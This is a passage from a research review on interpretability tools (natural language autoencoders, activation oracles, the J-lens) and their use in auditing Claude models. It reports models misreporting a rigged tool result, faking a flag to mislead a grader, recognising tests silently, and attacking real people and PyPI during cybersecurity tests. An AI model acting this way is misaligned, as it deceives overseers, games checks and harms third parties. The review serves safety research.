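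In a separate experiment with artificial stories, Dingeto found that such substitutions do occur. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer used some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor trained separately relied on it much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found only small losses. Those tests are good evidence against codes based on phrasing or order, but they would miss a substitution like "Lisbon", because all three changes preserve it.

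The loss function also fails to reward some true information. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length one, the lowest achievable average error given an explanation is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that the explanation leaves possible. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no explanation, μ is zero and the error is 2. A true explanation that rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero, so it earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise, a task in which ruling out north and south does help. In three models it kept much of the gain in usefulness, with less growth in unsupported claims.

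Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims more directly. In a short final phase of training, they rewarded claims that a language model judged true of the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the reward throughout training had made the explanations vague. They also found that longer training made explanations worse at revealing some things, such as when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving.

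Their most useful result for an auditor is that NLA explanations can reveal information a model encodes but can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period, giving it either the text or NLA explanations of a few of its own activations on that text. Qwen did better with the explanations for almost every wording of the question. This advantage may shrink in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

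### Activation oracles

An auditor who already has a question can put it to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. To insert an activation *v*, they added it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

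h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle can answer questions unlike those in its training, so the auditor doesn't need the new set of labels that a probe would require for each property. It even recovered some secrets that models had learned in fine-tuning and that never appeared in the prompt.

However, the wording of a question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple changes of wording shifted scores by ±10%. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" are about the same thing, but the second suggests a reason. An NLA explanation that mentions ethical concern is better evidence because no question suggested it.

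Oracles may also answer from the wrong source. Much of their training consists of predicting nearby words, so they can reconstruct the surrounding text and reason from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested for this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They took phrases such as "No, because it's a" from a model's reasoning about maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. The phrases were identical whether or not information was missing, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. In another test, about half of its answers were too vague to be useful.

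Some of these failures reflect how researchers score the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle asked whether a model was flattering the user almost always favoured "no", which gave it 50% accuracy. Yet its preference for "yes" relative to "no" was higher in a random case of flattery than in a random case without it 83% of the time. The researchers also sampled ten answers per case and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. On a task of guessing a secret word, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

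Agreement between samples can't reveal a feature that is missing from all of them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle's output omits it. NLAs may have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods might detect in its activations even though no verbalizer could describe it.

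## Does a model keep a small set of concepts ready for report and reasoning?

A language model can encode information that it can't readily report, as Bazzani and Mossing found when they gave Qwen explanations of its own activations. To find out what a model can report, and whether it reasons with the same information, researchers need a method for separating that information from the rest. Anthropic's July 2026 study of what Claude is disposed to put into words, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides such a method. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, but Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

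### Three ways to read words from an activation

The logit lens takes W_U, the fixed matrix that a transformer uses to score the next token after its last layer, and applies it to an earlier activation *h*, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model does before it applies W_U, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) explains that the logit lens works because the network must have its concepts in the format of W_U by the last layer, and the easiest way to do that is to keep them in that format throughout. Early layers match that format much less well. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens also favours certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

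The tuned lens is meant to compensate for the skipped layers. For each layer, researchers train a linear map plus a constant to match the model's final output. This predicts the answer well but tends to hide how the model reaches it. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", and the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant, which is the same for every input.

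Anthropic's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is based on the effects of small changes. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*. This alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. At position *t′*, the change is approximately

Δh(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

The matrix in brackets is called a Jacobian. Each of its entries is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation. The researchers average this matrix over all starting positions, all positions from there onwards, and a thousand passages of ordinary text:

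J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

The average then stands in for all the remaining layers:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

The J-lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top 10 or 25. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

Averaging helps separate a concept from how the model uses it in a particular passage. Suppose a direction stands for "coin". In 300 of the thousand passages, a small step along it raises the score for "coin" at a rate of 0.2. In one passage, where the answer should be "yes" if there is a coin, the step raises the score for "yes" at a rate of 0.8. The Jacobian from that passage alone would give "yes". Averaged over all thousand passages, the rates are 0.06 for "coin" and 0.0008 for "yes", so the lens labels the direction "coin".

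Each token also gets a direction of its own, called its J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it as

v = J(ℓ)ᵀu

where *u* is the vector that the last step of the model uses to score the token. A small step along *v* raises the token's score faster, on average, than a step of the same size in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use J-lens vectors to edit an activation as well as to read it.

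Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concept they knew. The J-lens found the concept most reliably in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is not its purpose.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests that the tuned lens does badly because it learns which later concepts usually follow from the present ones, so its output includes concepts the model hasn't computed yet. A tiny change to an activation doesn't trigger that further processing.

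Nanda also points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. For example, a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" long before that word is a likely next token.

### How large is the J-space?

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and sums of enough of them can produce practically any activation. To define a smaller set, the researchers allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative weights. The J-space is the set of activations of the form

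h = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and at most *k* of them above zero

The J-space component of any other activation is the nearest point in this set. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary comes from the vocabulary instead of from training.

How much of an activation the J-space accounts for depends on *k*. Suppose activations have two dimensions, three J-lens vectors point at 0°, 60° and 120°, and an activation of length one points at 30°. If *k* is 1, the nearest point in the J-space has length cos 30°, or about 0.87, and accounts for 75% of the activation's squared length. If *k* is 2, the J-space contains the activation itself, so the match is exact.

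The researchers therefore estimated how many vectors are active at once by adding J-lens vectors to the reconstruction until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically reached this point at about 25 vectors. With that many vectors, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

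The 25 vectors may not represent 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", its readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists among the commentators, argue that the number of separate ideas is therefore smaller. Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out an error in the opposite direction, since the count leaves out any concept without its own token.

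Another experiment measured capacity by having the model read lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers checked which of the words were among the top 25 tokens in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared, mostly the most recent ones, and any single layer had only one or two. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The readout evidently showed the category, and it changed quickly. After a list of animals, a single colour displaced most of the animal words.

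After a word leaves the J-space, attention can still retrieve it from earlier positions. The limit applies to what the model has ready at one point in the text.

Some tasks also seem to crowd out others. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. Citrus fruits and farm animals could both appear in the readout at the same token. But when the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead of thinking about farm animals, the fruit and the answer appeared together 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts.

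### Splitting a concept in two

The J-space is therefore not prominent when measured by variance. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped two concepts. They expressed part of the activation as amounts of two J-lens vectors, swapped the amounts, and left everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" would end up with 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby". When they did this to a model that had silently chosen soccer as its sport, it named rugby.

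This doesn't show that the J-space is special, because other parts of the activation might work just as well. The researchers therefore derived a full representation of each concept from the model's activation when asked to talk about it, and split that representation into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the swaps with each part scaled to the same size and counted how often the new concept reached the model's top five outputs.

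| What the researchers swapped | New concept in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

The result is strong, but J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that most affect what a model says, so they should do well in a test of what it says. Tests of silent reasoning are more informative. When asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps succeeded 70% of the time.

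Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model had the concept before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" vector just contains some of "8". The researchers also repeated the split using representations of each concept taken from other prompts that implied it. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space amounts fixed.

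The model can also use the same concept to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with four kinds of concept, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 swaps between number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that don't match the number tokens.

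### A passage in Spanish

The same information can also guide a model's behaviour either through the J-space or by a route outside it. The researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked it to do several things with each. At the tokens of the question, they then replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, such as "French" in place of "Spanish" for a Spanish passage.

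| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, with a French sentence added, switches language | Yes | Yes |

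The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task. The swap also left the activations over the passage unchanged, so the model could presumably still use those when it continued the text.

The altered model would have called the passage French while continuing it in Spanish. This is a problem for an auditor, because the report would have accurately reflected the model's J-space but been a poor guide to its writing. The experiment shows that a model's report and its related behaviour can depend on different representations. It doesn't show how often such mismatches occur without an intervention.

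### Counting characters

In the Spanish passage, the relevant word was in the J-space whether or not the model used it. In the next experiment, the model used information that was not in the J-space. To predict the next line break in a text with lines of limited width, a model must keep track of the line's length. The researchers gave the model such texts and either had it continue them or asked it how long a line was.

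When the model continued one of the texts, it broke the line at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the number of characters, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the readout. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S". The results were similar across eleven texts. Since the swap changed both answers, a general failure of such swaps on numbers can't explain why the line break didn't move.

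The question had therefore brought the count into the J-space. The same was true of other properties. When the model read a passage that called for an adjective next, it supplied one whether or not the researchers had asked about parts of speech, but "adjective" was in its J-space only if they had. This makes it harder to audit a model by asking it questions, because a question can make available a concept that the model had been using only in the background.

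Instructions can also put concepts in the J-space that are not true of the input. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout. The reading from a probe for the code's real language, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly affected a probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The J-space is thus an unreliable inventory of what a model represents about its surroundings, since it can include things the model is only imagining and leave out things it has detected.

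### What suppressing the J-space damages

The researchers tested the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any token among the unaltered model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid simply blocking the answer.

Even the heaviest version of this ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or finding an answer in a given text. But accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher also fell, to well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps partly substituted for the J-space.

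On ordinary text, most predictions changed little. Those that changed more often depended on inferring something unstated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model still wrote fluently but gave a more generic continuation.

The researchers interpret these results as a division between flexible and automatic processing. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. Yet performance fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition.

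The effect of removing a concept also depends on which layers it is removed from. In one test, the model read a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was told to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers left the model able to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing "France" from the later layers made the model less likely to say it in either case. An auditor who tested only the earlier or only the later layers would get an incomplete account of what the concept does.

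### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates the three. At some positions, the researchers couldn't interpret the top tokens.

Their partial remedy, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they average the model's activations at points in different passages where that word would naturally come next, then isolate how this average differs from the averages for other words. With the resulting vectors, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes misses intermediate steps and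 shows the answer instead.

J-lens readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could report, or they contain something the lens can't read. An experiment that didn't depend on the lens gave some evidence for a boundary near that depth. Researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Something changes at that depth, though reportable information could still exist earlier in another form.

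Finally, a single average can't describe every context. If a direction raises a token's score at a rate of 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it at the same rate in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens misses an effect present in every context. One response, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, is to sort each layer's activations into eight clusters, average the Jacobian within each cluster and combine the results. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the error from using a local approximation everywhere. They split the readout into predictions about the near future and a sparse set of concepts, and propose a modified lens that is better at recovering the right intermediate concept.

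A token can also rank high without being in the J-space. Its rank depends on how closely its vector lines up with the activation, so "dog", "Dog" and "puppy" may all rank high. But the sparse sum that defines the J-space has only about 25 active vectors, and it might include only one of these three. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared ranking with J-space membership and found a rank correlation of only 0.24. The concept's weight in the sparse sum was exactly zero in 90.9% of the activations.

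### Does it hold for other models?

Anthropic confirmed its main results on other Claude models, but outside researchers can't examine those models' internals. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 passages of text instead of a thousand. The J-lens needs one backward pass through the model per dimension and passage, so using fewer passages saves almost five million backward passes for a model with 5,000 dimensions. Anthropic's own tests suggest that even ten passages give a usable lens.

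The replication partly succeeded. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in text with typos, and swapping concepts had a weak effect on which concept the model reported having in mind. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. If so, swapping "France" for another country might work only because it also partly swaps in that country's capital. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing and thinks that models have some kind of working memory that the J-lens reads imperfectly.

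Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. The Qwen team also found that several of these tokens, meaning roughly "what does this mean?", appeared in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering the model away from them made it more likely to miss a pun or a cue to rhyme. These preliminary results suggest that what an auditor can see through the lens depends partly on which phrases have their own token.

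Other researchers have since made the method easier to test. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models, and *jspace lenses* for five. Anthropic has also applied the lens to safety tests, the effects of post-training and models with planted goals. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, but less so for confirming them, because it will miss some important concepts and produce many false positives.

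Butlin and colleagues accept that models can report and reason with some of their representations, but question whether these form a single system. The representations might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. Anthropic's best evidence for a shared mechanism is a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position to another. When the researchers switched off these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%, while its top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the researchers selected the heads by their average scores, and each head might carry only fragments of the J-space. They would be more convinced by heads that copied its contents more completely and accurately.

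## What have deployed models been found to represent about users, tests and tasks?

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in English, to investigate odd behaviour in its Claude models before release. NLA explanations contain many false statements, so a finding deserves much more weight when another method supports it.

### A wrong guess about a user's language

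Models can often infer things about users that the users never state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations of Claude's activations revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation gave enough clues. This doesn't quite show that Claude had inferred the traits, because the verbalizer, which writes the explanations, is itself a language model. If an activation encoded scalpels and night shifts, the verbalizer might infer "surgeon" on its own. But it receives only one activation at a time, so it has less to reason from than if it had the whole conversation.

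The evidence is better in a case where the model's guess about the user affected its replies. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 (versions saved partway through training) sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", so "vodka" does not seem to have prompted the Russian reply. According to the explanations, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

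Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted references to languages in the NLA explanations for five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language of the eventual reply were common well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the references had been made up, they would not have consistently matched the language of the reply.

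The cues in the prompts were so weak that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data: some fine-tuning examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left in the original language. They later found examples like this. A model trained on them could predict the reply better by inferring the prompt's original language. Inferring a "real" language was therefore probably correct for the faulty examples, but the model wrongly did the same for everyone else, much as the image classifier treated graffiti as a sign of a freight car.

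Removing the faulty examples and retraining the model would test the cause more directly. Still, the explanations led the researchers to predict a specific and rather unusual fault, which they could then look for without the NLA.

Bazzani and Mossing also studied traits such as native language in experiments with an open model, Qwen3-8B. They tested what the model could infer from a text, not whether it treats users differently as a result.

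### What changes in post-training

The faulty examples made the user's native language salient by accident. Post-training, which turns a general text predictor (a base model) into an assistant, also changes what a model represents while it reads a user's message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens to compare a post-trained Claude model with its base model. After post-training, the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the message. The paper describes this as the J-space acquiring the Assistant's "point of view".

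A base model has learned to continue any document, so while reading a user's message it presumably predicts what the user will write next, whereas the post-trained model is already preparing its response. A word that an auditor sees in the J-lens readout might therefore describe the user's situation or the Assistant's reaction to it, and the J-lens doesn't show which.

Some of the readouts seemed to concern the model's own behaviour. "Fictional" appeared when the model played a character other than Claude, and "BUT" appeared when the researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences. "Damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

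The researchers also changed the J-space deliberately by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained it on what to do then. In those situations, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This shows that the model was using the representations. The words alone would have been weak evidence of that, because a model could be disposed to talk about honesty without acting on it.

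### Tool results and graders

The J-lens can also pick up a model's assessment of the material it is working on. In examples from the same study, it showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticing a bug in some code, identifying what a protein does from its raw sequence, and flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection (instructions planted in content the model reads).

In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's automated tests found that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

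The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool, then went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence one another and the output. The graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was processing the problem. When the model gave its answer, it attended to both its own number and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

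The explanations also contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, not before it. The researchers therefore think that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to mislead the user. The attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from but doesn't settle what the references to deception mean.

A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview gives more worrying evidence about intentions. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA explanations described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it, but none of this reasoning appeared in the text the model wrote.

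Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false. The evidence for the motive comes mainly from the NLA, and a single transcript can't show how often the model reasons this way.

A simpler experiment on Opus 4.6 provides some independent evidence that models respond to graders without mentioning them. In one test, the researchers asked the model for an odd number but set a reward for even ones. When they removed the reward, the model always gave an odd number, so the reward had affected its answers, although the model never mentioned it. However, the behaviour was sensitive to changes in the prompt, and the NLA explanations included a suspicion that the exercise might be an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

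### How often does a model recognise a test?

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test reveals little about how it will behave once deployed. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to have it shut down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

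To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an NLA explanation for each one. Another model then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of a test. If at least one did, they counted the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time.

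They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine tests of capability. The measure was above 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model did not mention a test in any transcript. On ordinary coding sessions by Anthropic's staff it was 4%, or two transcripts out of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had at least detected something relevant. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate for such sessions could plausibly be above 10%, so an evaluation that scored just over 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use.

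The measure also found less awareness on the blackmail test than the model expressed in writing. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 would often miss the sentence where the model mentioned a test. Even the explanations for tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test.

### Checking the measure against changes in the situation

These results can't be checked against what the model believed, because there is no record of it. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in ways that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and looked at whether the measure moved in the same direction.

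One such change was between real use and evaluations, and the measure was generally higher on evaluations. The researchers also steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't. They scaled this difference to a tenth of the normal activation size and added it to every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it.

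The steering result is partly to be expected, because the researchers put a "testing" direction into the same activations that the NLA reads. It shows that the NLA can detect that direction, but not that the model ordinarily uses it when it recognises a test. The most useful evidence on this comes from three alignment evaluations in which subtracting the direction steadily reduced both the NLA measure and the model's own references to testing.

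In their remaining check, Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic without changing the task. One chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. The measure was lower or the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

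A model could recognise the format of an exam question without concluding that anyone was testing it. The researchers tried to exclude explanations that only described the format, but they counted one that described a task as consistent with SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. In that case, the model may have been recognising a familiar data set more than suspecting that the current conversation was a test.

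All three checks support using the measure to compare conditions, but they don't calibrate it. Suppose each token has an independent 0.1% chance of producing an explanation that counts as aware. Checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts, and checking 500 would flag about 39%, without any change in the model. A result of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that it is convinced of a test in a fifth of its conversations.

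Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be simpler. But the question could lead the model to connect clues it hadn't connected during the task, and the answer is useful only if it is honest.

None of this establishes that recognising a test changes what the model does, but the J-lens study provides more direct evidence. It found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during alignment evaluations, and removing those representations sometimes led to new malicious behaviour. In those cases, the model's good behaviour depended partly on treating the situation as unreal.

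### When the target was a real person

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to its targets as "personas". The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

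Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They replayed the run from just before the attack, with another model simulating the internet. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is often condensed into a summary from which it continues. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

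With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 additions, it prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

The model could therefore report that its target was real, but this information had no measurable effect on whether it attacked. A small effect could have gone unnoticed because the model attacked almost every time. It is also unclear whether the model had concluded that the target was real while it was attacking. Asking about the target may have made the information available, just as the line lengths entered the J-space only when someone asked about them.

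Examining the model's activations during the attack might help settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues based their findings only on the model's actions, written reasoning and answers.

Anthropic did examine the model's internal states in its September 2026 assessment of a different incident. Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. In 44 of the 234 actions in which it called its surroundings a simulation (19%), the NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA explanation described a real one.

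The template lens also found slightly more signs of uncertainty when the model called its environment simulated. Representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The 19% would be more informative if we knew how often the NLA describes a simulated environment as real, since "real" might just be a natural word for a convincing payment page.

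The behavioural evidence is clearer. When Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise such signs, but something about the context made it much less likely to do so.

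Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but didn't go ahead with the upload significantly more or less often. A line stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

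This seems to conflict with AISI's replay, where explicit statements made no difference. The position of the information may explain the conflict. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. In AISI's replay, the additions were part of a long summary, and the model could then continue for up to 50 turns.

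Models can also differ in which features of a situation affect their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model was more sensitive to whether its target was real. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement described a simulation.

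In AISI's replay, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Claude, showed a gap between their answers and actions. They frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that doing so would harm real people. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found clear evidence of a gap in three Claude models but not in OpenAI's.

AISI also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. These statements were correct, but OpenAI has also reported signs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation, so such statements are not reliable evidence that a situation is simulated.

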